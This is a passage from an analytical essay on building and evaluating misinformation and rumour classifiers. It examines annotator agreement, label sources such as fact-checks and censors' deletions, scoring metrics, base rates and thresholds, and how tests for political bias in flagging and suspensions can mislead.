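The authors call Q6 objective, but its low kappa seems inconsistent with that. Low agreement does not prove that a question lacks a right answer. Two doctors can disagree about whether an X-ray shows a broken bone, but a better scan can settle the matter. No equivalent exists for whether a tweet "can cause" panic, because annotators are predicting how strangers will react.

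Most people who use the dataset will see only the final label, which could easily change when kappa is 0.4. In the example, a majority vote marks the rigged tender as not harmful. If one of the five annotators in that majority changes their label, the post is marked as harmful, while kappa falls only from 0.40 to 0.39. The classifier is then trained on an accurate report of corruption as an example of harm.

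Political views could easily produce such a switch. Suppose the two people who thought the tender post harmful support the mayor and the other three do not. Replacing one of those three with another supporter would be enough to change the label, even if everyone involved was careful and honest. Annotators recruited from a single party, ministry or newsroom may agree more often than a mixed group because they share assumptions. Five people from the mayor's press office might all mark (a), (b) and (c) as harmful and (d) as not harmful, which would give a kappa of 1, or perfect agreement.

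A buyer who hears that a system's labels have "substantial agreement" should also ask who the annotators were. For posts about a politician, computing the labels separately for annotators who support and oppose the politician is a useful check. If the two groups agree on (a) but split on (b), the dispute is about politics, and longer instructions probably won't remove it.

The pilot team resolved disagreements through discussion. Between two and five annotators first labelled a batch of 25 to 50 tweets independently. They then discussed the tweets on which they differed and took any remaining disagreements to a meeting of all the authors. When a discussion led them to change the instructions, they reviewed their earlier labels for that question. This process catches plain mistakes such as a missed joke, but it also turns a 3–2 split into a single answer, so a classifier trained on the result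 cannot distinguish a contested label from a unanimous one. Keeping the individual votes would take almost no extra work and would let later users exclude posts on which the annotators were divided.

### When ten answers become two

Merging answers can also remove the annotators' reasons from the data. Alam and colleagues describe merging every "yes" answer to a question into one "yes", and every "no" into one "no", as a convenience. They drop the tweets marked "not sure". Merging is attractive because a few hundred tweets spread over ten answers leave some answers with almost no examples. In the pilot, annotators marked only two English tweets as deserving government attention because they raised a question. Classifiers also score better on two categories than on ten.

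Merging answers suits some questions better than others. On a scale from "definitely not harmful" to "definitely harmful", merging loses how confident the annotator was, but every "yes" still means that the annotator leaned towards "harmful". The answers to Q7 don't lie on a scale, so merging gives the same label to a question about whether the virus will fade in summer, a piece of advice for the health ministry, a dangerous conspiracy theory and an attack on the prime minister. An official who receives a flagged post can't tell from the flag whether to answer its author, thank them or investigate them.

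The merged category also consists mostly of a few common reasons. Since 81 of its 179 English tweets blame the authorities, a classifier can do well by learning the vocabulary of political complaint. Without being told to look for critics, it would then probably flag new complaints readily and miss rare but useful posts, such as a pharmacist's question about a shortage.

*Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (Shaar, Alam and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that used only the merged labels. The organisers kept the seven questions, added Bulgarian, and offered 9,101 tweets: 4,056 in Arabic, 3,707 in Bulgarian and 1,338 in English. Teams built programs to predict the "yes" or "no" answer to each question for every tweet. Blaming the authorities remained an example of what deserves a government's attention, but the data no longer showed which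 tweets had qualified for that reason.

The competition's guidance also gave a new explanation of Q4, under which a tweet is harmful if its content "aims to and can negatively affect" society or a particular person, company or product, or if it could spread rumours about them. The mention of aims narrows the question somewhat, since a resident who only asks who owns the building firm may not intend any damage. But it does not protect a reporter who publishes the tender documents because she wants the mayor to resign.

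Later work applied the questions to fact-checking. Sundriyal, Akhtar and Chakraborty (2023), in *Leveraging Social Discourse to Measure Check-worthiness of Claims for Fact-checking*, mention a 2022 competition, CheckThat!, in which 19 teams predicted which tweets about COVID-19 and politics someone ought to verify. For their own dataset, CheckIt, they adapted six of the seven questions and left out Q4, which covers harm to individuals. Their annotators labelled 5,920 separate claims, so a tweet with three claims gets three sets of labels.

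Splitting tweets this way helps with political speech. One of their examples is a tweet that claims COVID-19 causes lasting damage, accuses governments of lying about its severity, and calls the government ignorant. They treat the accusation of lying as worth checking, but not the remark about ignorance. Under the original scheme, the whole tweet, insult included, would have received one label. The same method would separate a critic's claim that the mayor's brother owns part of the firm from the remark that the mayor is a disgrace, even when the critic writes both together.

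In CheckIt, government attention is one of six grounds that help to explain why a claim deserves checking, and is no longer a separate service to officials. This use is milder because the flag leads to a fact-checker. Annotators said "yes" to it for 2,495 claims, or 42%. The team reports an average kappa of 0.73, using a related formula for pairs of annotators. This is well above most of the pilot's values, but the average combines easy and hard questions, so it does not show that annotators agreed about harm or about what governments should see.

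### Starting from a false claim

Fact-checkers, by contrast, rank harms because they can't check everything. Sehat, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 of them from 15 countries and found that few had a systematic way to choose what to check. Most relied on their own judgement and on discussion with colleagues. The researchers offered them a questionnaire called FABLE, named after five things that can make a false message more urgent: social fragmentation, actionability, believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness. A message is more actionable, for instance, if it names a person's workplace or sets a time to gather there.

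Trust is covered under fragmentation, where users note whether a message questions trust in public institutions or how they function. Similar items cover science, the media and elections. The report of the rigged tender would clearly count. Sehat and colleagues saw this danger, and they say that hard questions about public institutions are appropriate and that a certain amount of distrust may be necessary. They are concerned about repeated questions that sow mistrust in combination with inaccurate information.

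If FABLE puts the story about the mayor's brother near the top of the list, a fact-checker looks up who owns the firm, and the public gains whether the story turns out to be true or false. But the researchers also suggest that the questionnaire could help with content moderation and guide language models in screening posts. A platform that used the same ranking to decide which posts to hide, before anyone had checked them, would hide the story because it raised a serious question about a public official.

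One of their examples comes close to this. In it, a candidate accuses a rival of sexual assault, and they say the post raises concerns about fragmentation because it touches on public institutions and the democratic process. They do not say whether the accusation is true. Their concern makes sense as a reason to investigate quickly, since voters need to know whether it is true before they vote.

FABLE does not produce a total score, and one of the experts who reviewed it warned against adding the dimensions together. A total would hide the reason for the urgency, much as a merged "yes" does. Only four experts reviewed the final questionnaire, and its designers say that this is not robust validation.

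The British fact-checking charity Full Fact had earlier proposed a way to judge large incidents, such as a surge of falsehoods about an epidemic. As Sehat and colleagues describe it, the main considerations are scale, the people affected, novelty, polarisation and gravity. A later model has much stricter criteria for what counts as harm. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), Full Fact and a researcher from the University of Westminster applied this model to 112 items that Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. All the items involved content that AI had created or altered, or might have.

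The model defines harm as an objectively verifiable injury to the interests of a person, a group or society. A false belief does not qualify, and neither does a moment of fear or anger. Fact-checkers work through a series of questions, and an item drops out at the first failure:

- Does the claim create a substantially false understanding? Seventeen items failed here. An AI-made picture of Nicolás Maduro in American custody was fake, but he was in American custody.
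- Would acting on the belief have any real consequence? Nineteen failed, including fake pictures of the former prime minister Rishi Sunak in a hospital bed. He was not running for anything, so the worst outcome was a needless get-well card.
- Do enough people believe it? Twenty-four failed. More than 1.8 million people saw a video of a cruise ship dumping sewage, but the replies were overwhelmingly sceptical.
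- Can those who believe it act on it, and would they want to? Six failed.

The remaining 46 items (41%) had the potential to cause a specific harm. The model also requires earlier research showing that similar claims have had similar effects in similar circumstances.

The study treats each of the 94 substantially false items, out of 112, as giving the public slightly more reason to distrust information in general. It also lists reduced trust in, and engagement with, the police and courts as one of eight fields of specific harm. Three items fell into that field: two fake images of police officers kneeling before a group of Muslims, and a fake video of a soldier berating a policeman. Lower trust in the government has no field of its own, although more than half of the items misrepresented what leading politicians had done or said. Many of these imitated the then prime minister, Keir Starmer,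 announcing fines and charges that did not exist.

Those imitations instead come under changes in social and political attitudes that might affect political outcomes. This field is broad enough to include lost trust again. A voter who believes that Starmer plans to fine people for using their heating at night will think less of the government, and may vote differently. The study can count this as harm because a vote based on a fake announcement does injure the voter. But Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether such items changed anyone's attitudes. They found only that the conditions for an effect were present.

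Falsehood is the first test in this model, so only one of the four posts about the mayor, the invented bribe, could reach the questions about consequences. The COVID-19 scheme has separate questions for harm and falsehood, so a post can be labelled harmful whether or not it is labelled false.

Applying the British model takes labour and a good deal of judgement. An annotator can answer Q6 after reading a tweet, but the British model requires evidence on 14 points, including the size of the audience and how people replied. Doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined the model and noted that such complex predictions could lead to inconsistent findings. Full Fact's team responded by reviewing its results again. That is feasible for 112 items, but a platform could hardly do it for every post about a mayor.

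### Labels that come from someone else's verdict

Many developers avoid these costs by collecting existing judgements. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification*. Two social scientists and two data scientists at the University of Bristol met regularly for about eight months while the data scientists built a misinformation classifier. They called their method co-ethnographic because both sides observed the work and wrote it up together. They looked for choices that could have led to a different system if made differently, such as how to define the problem, which inputs to use and whose verdicts to accept as true.

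The project's dataset contains roughly 13,000 claims in 41 languages and more than 20 million related tweets. The labels come from 115 fact-checking organisations, and about 95% of the claims are labelled "misinformation". This share reflects how fact-checkers work. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues explain that Full Fact may drop an investigation that is inconclusive or finds nothing wrong, so its published checks lean towards false claims. The fact-checkers in the FABLE interviews also tended to avoid opinions and rumours that were too hard to settle.

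Such a dataset therefore contains many claims like the invented bribe, provided that someone could disprove them. It contains few accurate reports like the one about the tender, because fact-checkers have little reason to write about them. The story about the brother would probably be missing until the inquiry reported, and the harsh opinion would be missing altogether. A classifier trained on thousands of false accusations against politicians and very few true ones may well learn to treat accusing a politician as a sign of falsehood.

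Developers must also convert fact-checkers' verdicts into labels. Many organisations use grades such as "mostly true" or "mostly false", so a developer who wants two categories must decide where each grade belongs. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that technical papers rarely explain these decisions or say why a source counts as authoritative. They consider fact-checking useful, but argue that fact-checkers have political and commercial interests like anyone else and that automation repeats their errors on a larger scale.

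In China, labels can come from censors' decisions. The organisers of the 2021 competition ran a second task with 1,890 posts from the microblogging site Sina Weibo, collected between August and December 2018 and labelled only by whether the platform had removed them. Shaar and colleagues called the task censorship detection and condemned governments that hide information from their citizens. The platform had removed 48 of the 53 posts about child abuse at a kindergarten, compared with 70 of the 175 about patriotism. A classifier trained on these labels would rate posts that mention the kindergarten as likely to be removed, but its predictions would not show whether any child had been abused.

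Renaming the "removed" column "rumour" would not change how the classifier works, but its users would believe that it detected falsehoods. The labels would also be an unreliable record of criticism. Shaar and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese censors delete posts that could lead to collective action even when those posts support the state.

A platform's rulings on reported rumours, or official refutations, can also supply training labels. They are better evidence than deletion because somebody has addressed the claim. But when the claim is about the government, these labels, like any official denial, may mark a true claim as false. A classifier trained on official verdicts from January 2020 would have been likely to flag other doctors who repeated Li Wenliang's warning. Before relying on such labels, a developer could check a sample of refuted claims about officials against evidence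 from courts, journalists or documents that the officials did not control.

Even without interference, labels made for one political culture may not work in another. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026), a position paper by one of the organisers of the 2021 competition, argues that such categories do not transfer reliably, and cites work on Arabic political texts in which this happened within a single language family. Irony and indirect speech cause particular trouble because a reader from elsewhere may take them literally. The joke option in the COVID-19 scheme protects a satirist only if the annotator recognises the joke. Residents of the mayor's city should therefore label posts about the mayor, though they are also the people most likely to have strong feelings about him.

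Labels can also become outdated. For most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed the claim that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. In early 2021, calls to take it seriously grew, and fact-checkers changed their position. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues report that, during the dispute, Facebook automatically labelled an article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, then corrected the label after the news outlet complained. The claim had gone from "false" to "open" without being proved true, and a dataset with only two categories has no label for an open question.

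In the week it appears, the story about the mayor's brother should be labelled "unverified", with the date and the name of whoever supplied the verdict. When the inquiry reports, someone can find the entry, change it and retrain the classifier. If the dataset contains only "false", entered because city hall denied the story, nobody will know which labels to reopen if city hall turns out to have been wrong.

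## Training a classifier and reading its scores

A developer with labelled posts keeps some back for testing and trains a classifier on the rest. For each training post, the program computes a number between 0 and 1, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal settings to bring the two closer. After many rounds, it can score posts that nobody has labelled. Developers often call this number a probability, but its meaning depends on the labels. If the labels came from city hall's denials, a score of 0.9 means that a post closely resembles the ones city hall denied.

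### How a post becomes a score

The earliest systems used clues that researchers chose by hand. *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2018) lists many of these, including question marks, first-person pronouns, web links and emotional words.

Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter (2016), in *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media*, combined such clues with details of the poster's account, such as its age. Their program also used its classifications of earlier tweets about the same event. They trained it on four news events and tested it on a fifth, repeating this until each event had served as the test. Its precision, the share of flagged tweets that were rumours, was 0.667, and its recall, the share of rumours that it flagged, was 0.556.

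Later systems start from a language model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns from a large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled posts. To score a new post, the program works through these steps:

1. It splits the post into words and fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers.
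2. Layers of calculation adjust each list according to the surrounding words, so "rigged" gets different numbers in "rigged tender" and "rigged sailing boat".
3. It condenses the results into one list, *x*, for the whole post.
4. It multiplies *x* by a list of learned weights, *w*, adds a constant, *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

The usual conversion is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

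If the total for the invented bribe (a) is 1.4, its score is 0.80. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every post that scores above it. The system flags (a) at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

A model of this kind uses only the wording. It processes the link to the tender documents in (b) as just a string of characters. The invented bribe (a) and the story about the mayor's brother (c) look much alike, so they may well get similar scores.

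Other models also use the replies. *RumorGuard* (Xia and Jia, 2026) represents a conversation as a network in which each post is a point and each reply is a line between two points. The program combines each post's numbers with those of its neighbours and estimates how useful each post is for the decision, so a reply that asks for a source can count for more than a joke. These models need replies, and RumorGuard's accuracy is relatively low when only the original post exists.

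Replies can also mislead. Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter tested an older method that looked for replies such as "is this true?", and it found only 6.5% of the rumours. During the Ferguson protests, users did not question tweets claiming that police had shot Michael Brown ten times, although an autopsy later put the number at six. A mayor's supporters could fill the replies to an accurate report with accusations of lying, and a model that had learned to treat such replies as a warning sign would raise the report's score.

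Large language models let operators replace many of the labels with written instructions. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. The operator gives the model a task, a policy and a post, and the model returns a probability that the post breaks the policy. A threshold turns that probability into a decision, as before.

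OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two freely available models that label text according to a policy. In an internal test with several policies at once, the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy. This measure is strict because one mistake under any policy counts as a failure. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could outperform these models.

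A language model with web access could open the tender documents and confirm (b), which is an advance on a model that works from wording alone. It cannot confirm (c) in the week of posting if nobody has published the firm's ownership records. None of these models can observe a post's future effect on trust, so a model trained on trust labels predicts annotators' guesses about that effect.

### Why the margin matters more than the score

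The 2021 competition on COVID-19 tweets shows how easily a good score can mislead. Its organisers used a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the "yes" posts and the "no" posts according to how many posts each group contains, so the larger group counts for more. Suppose 88 of 100 tweets are "no" and a program answers "no" every time. It scores 0.94 on the "no" tweets and 0 on the "yes" tweets, for a weighted F1 of 0.82, even though it found none of the 12 "yes" tweets.

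Shaar and colleagues report the score for always giving the commoner answer alongside the teams' results. For English, five of the seven questions came out like this:

| Question | Always the commoner answer | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Q2. Does it appear to contain false information? | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| Q3. Will it interest the general public? | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Q4. Is it harmful to society, a person, a company or a product? | 0.770 | 0.873 |
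| Q6. Is it harmful to society? | 0.873 | 0.940 |
| Q7. Should a government entity pay attention to it? | 0.821 | 0.889 |

Every test tweet had the same answer on public interest, so a program that always gave that answer would have got a perfect score. All eight teams scored lower, with the best at 0.987.

On government attention, the best English result came from a team that fine-tuned six BERT-type models and combined their predictions by voting. This system scored 0.889, against a baseline of 0.821 for always giving the more common answer. The best-ranked Arabic system scored 0.690, against a baseline of 0.579. Much of the difference between the two scores arises because the more common answer made up a larger share of the English test. The Arabic system beat its baseline by more (0.111 against 0.068), but the English system covered more of the distance from its baseline to a perfect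 score (38% against 26%).

The English systems made progress on the questions about harm and government attention, but none beat guessing on the question about false information. That was a weak test, because only about one English test tweet in twenty had the rarer answer. The best Arabic and Bulgarian systems beat guessing on the same question by 0.035 and 0.004. Small margins are still to be expected from programs that work from wording, because a false number looks much like a true one, while blame and alarm often show in a tweet's vocabulary.

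### The same method with a censor's labels

One team entered the competition's other task, predicting which of 1,890 Weibo posts the platform had removed. It fine-tuned a Chinese language model, much as the COVID-19 teams had done with English and Arabic ones, and predicted 64% of the test posts correctly. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. The best baseline, a small neural network from earlier research, reached 80% using features such as readability, idioms and emotional tone. Censored posts tended to be more negative, while uncensored ones more often contained words about leisure, reward and money.

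Training used posts labelled "yes" or "no" in both tasks, so it worked the same way. The 80% therefore measures how well the network reproduced Weibo's decisions. A ministry could advertise a similar figure for a system that finds "harmful rumours".

The sole entrant's weaker result is little reassurance to people worried about automated censorship, because the team had only 1,512 training posts and a platform that kept its own deletion records could train on millions.

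Operators can now easily change how posts are labelled. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that compares each new post with a library of earlier decisions. A policy change altered the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 test posts, and the operator could apply the new policy by editing the library, without retraining the model. This is useful when a platform discovers that its rule against medical falsehoods also catches patients' questions. It would be just as useful to an official who wanted to replace "false claims about voting" with "claims that lower confidence in the election office".

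Improving a rumour detector can also affect critics of the authorities. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compares two versions of a detector on tweets from the European project PHEME. The author of one tweet accused Ferguson police of beating an innocent man and then charging him for bleeding on them. The weaker version flagged this tweet in 2 of 15 training runs, and the better version flagged it in 9. Both were trained to detect rumours as PHEME defined them, so the extra flags counted as successes. The better version would give a newsroom a better list of leads, but a platform that used it to hide flagged posts would hide more accusations against the police.

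### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems score well when the test resembles their training data. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) combines a language model with a reply network, and its accuracy on the PHEME events often exceeds 85%. The test followed the standard benchmark, which lets the system use information that became available after a post first appeared.

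Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RAAR*, chose the harder PHEME events and gave the posts to GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and two DeepSeek models without any examples to learn from. The models' F1 scores were between 0.48 and 0.55, compared with 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of fake and genuine news stories. Stronger models have appeared since. The question itself may also have lowered the PHEME scores, because PHEME counts a true story as a rumour if it was unverified at the time, and a model that knows the story is true may answer "no".

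Results are also poor when a system has to decide early. In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave three small or older language models only the first post of each PHEME conversation. The models scored between 0.46 and 0.60 on macro-F1, which averages the scores for "rumour" and "not a rumour" equally, so a program can't do well by ignoring the smaller group. The researchers' own system, which decides when it has read enough, scored 0.646 after reading about a fifth of the posts on average.

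Scores fall further when the subject is new. When Zeng and colleagues trained that system on PHEME and tested it on COVID-19 tweets, it scored 0.521, compared with 0.586 after training on COVID-19 tweets. Politicians' claims also change over time. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) reports tests in which models had to find false claims that Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, made months after those in their training data. Scores ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 depending on the month.

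An 85% score on old, completed conversations is therefore weak evidence for a buyer who wants to flag new accusations against a mayor. The early tests are closer to the buyer's problem, but their models are no longer the best available.

### A million posts

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags when the posts it is meant to find are rare. Suppose people write 1,000,000 posts about public affairs in a month, of which 10,000 are false and damaging, 200,000 are legitimate criticism, and 790,000 are about other things. A system catches 90% of the false and damaging posts, but it also flags 20% of the criticism and 1% of the rest.

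| Kind of post | Posts | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| False and damaging | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Legitimate criticism | 200,000 | 20% | 40,000 |
| Other | 790,000 | 1% | 7,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 56,900 |

Only 9,000 of the 56,900 flags are correct, so precision is 15.8%. About 70% of the flags fall on legitimate criticism. Yet the overall false positive rate, the share of posts outside the target group that the system wrongly flags, is 4.8% (47,900 of 990,000). A supplier could truthfully advertise that the system catches nine in ten damaging falsehoods and wrongly flags fewer than one in twenty other posts.

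The supplier could also advertise a weighted F1 of 0.97, but a program that never flagged anything would score higher, at 0.985. Accuracy has the same defect, since the system would score 95.1% and the program that flagged nothing would score 99%.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all posts that belong to the category sought, which here is 1%. Precision depends on it as follows:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

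With these figures, precision is (0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.0484 × 0.99), or 0.158. If the supplier had tested the same system on equal numbers of target posts and other posts, the base rate would have been 50% and precision about 95%.

Tests on the social network Bluesky show the same effect in real data. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave four models the platform's written policy, which covers topics such as threats, pornography and self-harm. The models' precision was 0.87 to 0.88 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of them unsafe. Precision fell to between 0.31 and 0.55 on 1,000 random posts, of which human reviewers judged 2.7% unsafe.

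Giving the models detailed rules and exceptions, rather than short definitions alone, roughly halved the share of random posts they flagged. The models also flagged none of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets, universities and government bodies, but this doesn't show how often a system would flag an angry resident. A test of a trust criterion needs a large sample of legitimate criticism, with its error rate reported separately, because the error rate in the example was 4.8% overall but 20% for critics. Even among critics, the rate may differ between the mayor's supporters and opponents.

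### Moving the threshold

An operator who thinks the system flags too much can raise the threshold. Suppose this has the following effects on the same million posts:

| Threshold | Falsehoods caught | Criticism flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision | Falsehoods missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,700 | 80,000 | 39,500 | 7.5% | 300 |
| Original | 9,000 | 40,000 | 7,900 | 15.8% | 1,000 |
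| High | 6,000 | 16,000 | 1,580 | 25.4% | 4,000 |
| Very high | 3,000 | 4,000 | 395 | 40.6% | 7,000 |

At the highest threshold the system flags a tenth as much criticism as it did originally, but it misses 70% of the falsehoods. Critics still receive more flags than people who posted damaging falsehoods do.

The right threshold depends on what a flag does. If it only puts a post on a fact-checker's list, a low threshold may be acceptable, though reviewing the posts takes time. The Swiss journalists who labelled the Ferguson tweets averaged 23.5 seconds a thread. At that speed, one person would need about 370 hours just to decide which of the original 56,900 flagged posts were rumours. If a flag hides a post automatically, even the highest threshold in the table hides 4,000 pieces of legitimate criticism a month.

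No threshold can separate posts that score alike. If the invented bribe (a) gets 0.86 and the story about the mayor's brother (c) gets 0.84, almost any setting that catches the first also catches the second. To catch 90% of the falsehoods with half its flags correct, the system could wrongly flag at most 9,000 posts. Other posts already account for 7,900 of those, which leaves 1,100 for the 200,000 pieces of criticism, or about one in 180. The system in the example flags one in five. Closing that gap would take more information, such as the firm's ownership records.

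### Flagging before the facts are known

Rumours spread mostly before anyone has established the truth, so a system that waits for the truth may act too late. Zeng and colleagues give the example of the July 2024 knife attack in Southport, England. Within two hours, people online were falsely describing the attacker as a Muslim immigrant, and violent riots followed. An early warning that the story was unconfirmed would have been accurate and might have helped.

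The danger is that many early rumours are true. A 2015 study by Zubiaga and colleagues recorded how each of 330 Twitter threads turned out. *ISBC* (2026) gives the counts for a larger PHEME set, which covers five of the same nine events.

| Eventual status | 2015 study | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| True | 159 (48%) | 1,008 (51%) |
| False | 68 (21%) | 393 (20%) |
| Still unverified | 103 (31%) | 571 (29%) |
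| Total | 330 | 1,972 |

A perfect rumour detector that flagged all of these rumours when they first appeared would have flagged more than two true stories for every false one. None of those flags would count as an error, because "rumour" here means an unverified claim, but the flags on true stories would become errors if the platform treated them as findings of falsehood. The figures come mostly from widely shared posts about breaking news, so the proportions for gossip about a mayor could be quite different.

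Waiting a few hours would have helped with some of these threads. In the 2015 study, the median true rumour took about 2 hours to resolve, and the median false one over 14. Most of the true rumours had been confirmed by the fifth hour, so a system that acted only then would have spared them, but most of the false ones would have kept circulating during the wait. These timings cover only the 129 threads for which the researchers found the tweet that resolved the rumour, and many rumours from the Ferguson protests remained unresolved.

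The story about the mayor's brother (c) takes months to resolve because city hall and the firm hold the records. A rule that hid claims until someone confirmed them would give the mayor a reason to delay publishing those records. The same rule would do little harm when applied to a rumour about a closed bridge, since anyone nearby could go and look.

Tests run years later can hide this problem, because the system may have access to the answer. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked a language model to judge 2,513 claims as true or false. Its accuracy was 78.2% with only evidence they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% with later evidence too. For 54% of the claims they could find no evidence dated before the claim, though some undated pages may have existed at the time.

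The model's training data was another source of hindsight. When Lu and Setiawan gave the model claims without any evidence, it correctly labelled 42% of the true ones. After they replaced names, places and dates with placeholders, that fell to 13%. The model had rated the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as certainly true, but rejected it once the names and date were replaced. An older model, trained before almost all of the events, showed no such fall, which suggests that the newer one had been drawing on outcomes in its training data.

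A language model's training data doesn't include the outcome of breaking news, and the model may invent one. *CANDY* (2025), a test of language models on Chinese misinformation, found that many of them imitated the style of a news report but sacrificed accuracy. Rewording claims as questions reduced the problem, and only 14% of the resulting answers contained invented facts.

If a developer tests a system on (c) after the inquiry has reported, the system may correctly label the story true. That result doesn't show how it would have labelled the story in the week it was posted, when the only official statement might have been city hall's denial. A fair test would give the system only the post and whatever was public that week, and would accept "unverified" as the correct answer.

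## Testing for political bias

People use "political bias" for at least three faults in a detection system. The system may flag one side's posts more often. It may make more mistakes about one side's posts. Or it may follow a rule that favours one side even when it applies the rule correctly. Each fault needs its own test, and arguments about biased platforms often go wrong because one person is counting flags while the other is counting errors.

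### Flags, errors and rules

Suppose the mayor's supporters and opponents each write 1,000 posts that make factual claims. If 5% of the supporters' posts and 15% of the opponents' posts are false, a perfect detector of falsehoods will flag 50 supporters' posts and 150 opponents' posts. The opponents get three times as many flags even though the detector made no mistakes.

An operator embarrassed by that ratio could set a quota of 100 flags for each side. The quota would create errors even if the system still ranked every post correctly.

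| System | Side | False posts | Flags | Accurate posts flagged | Falsehoods missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | Supporters | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect detector | Opponents | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal quotas | Supporters | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Equal quotas | Opponents | 150 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Real detectors make mistakes even without a quota. Suppose one catches 90% of falsehoods and wrongly flags 4% of accurate posts, whoever wrote them. It flags 83 supporters' posts, 38 of them wrongly, and 169 opponents' posts, 34 of them wrongly. Opponents can correctly complain that their side gets about twice as many flags, and supporters that 46% of the flags on their side are mistaken, compared with 20% on the other. The supplier can also correctly say that the error rates are identical. As long as a larger share of one side's posts are false, a detector that wrongly flags some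 accurate posts can't have both the same error rates and the same precision (the share of flags that are correct) for the two sides.

The best of these figures for judging fairness to speakers is the share of accurate posts that the system flags, because it compares people who did nothing wrong. In this example, it is 4% for everyone.

Now suppose the operator drops the test of falsehood and flags posts that may lower trust in the city government. If 300 of the opponents' posts and 30 of the supporters' posts criticise city hall, a classifier that applies this rule without error flags exactly those posts. If the opposition then wins the election and the two groups swap roles, the same rule flags 300 posts by the former supporters and 30 by the former opponents, so it now favours the other party.

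The figures of 300 and 30 are invented, but some gap of this kind is hard to doubt, since opposing a government consists largely of criticising it. *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, an article in the American magazine Reason, makes a related point about falsehoods. It treats as unsurprising that Donald Trump's supporters spread more claims of a stolen election in 2020, and supposes, without offering data, that Democrats spread more dubious excuses after losing in 2016.

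A rule against falsehood can also flag one side more than the other, but people on that side can avoid flags by checking what they post. If the rule instead flags posts that damage trust, critics can avoid flags only by not criticising. Extending the rule to all public figures would help a little by giving opposition politicians some protection too. The party in office would still benefit more, because it makes more decisions that people can complain about, such as who gets a bridge contract.

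### Why one side gets more sanctions

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, followed 9,000 Twitter users who had posted American election hashtags in October 2020, half of them for Donald Trump and half for Joe Biden. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to a summary by Mosleh (2024), *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*.

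The researchers then looked at what the two groups had shared before the election. They had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, 20 each from the most heavily shared mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news outlets. Conservatives often suspect fact-checkers of leaning left, so the team also collected ratings from 970 members of the public, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. By the public's ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user. Trump-hashtag users still shared more from low-quality sites when the team counted only Republicans' ratings.

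The team also simulated a neutral policy under which every low-quality link carried a 1% chance of suspension, whoever posted it. According to a passage reprinted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, this policy would have suspended 2.41 times as many Trump-hashtag users as Biden-hashtag users. The actual ratio was 4.4. The difference doesn't measure Twitter's bias, because the 1% was an arbitrary choice and nobody outside the company knows why it suspended each account. The researchers also estimated that accounts in the Trump group were more likely to be bots. Mosleh and his co-authors argue that unequal suspensions alone can't show bias, but they don't claim to have ruled it out.

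They found similar patterns in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, covering 16 countries. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports this difference among American politicians too. Sites listed as untrustworthy in one database made up 5.9% of Republicans' links in 2016–18 and 11.3% in 2020–22, but less than 1% of Democrats' links in both periods. These findings don't describe conservatives in general, because people who post about politics differ from those who don't, and the pattern could change with political leaders and issues.

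Ratings of websites are only a rough guide to whether a particular claim is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied individual posts on X, formerly Twitter, in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. X's Community Notes programme lets users propose corrective notes, which X publishes only when people who usually disagree rate them helpful. The researchers collected 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024.

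| Notes on posts by | Proposed | Share of proposed notes rated helpful | Share of all helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
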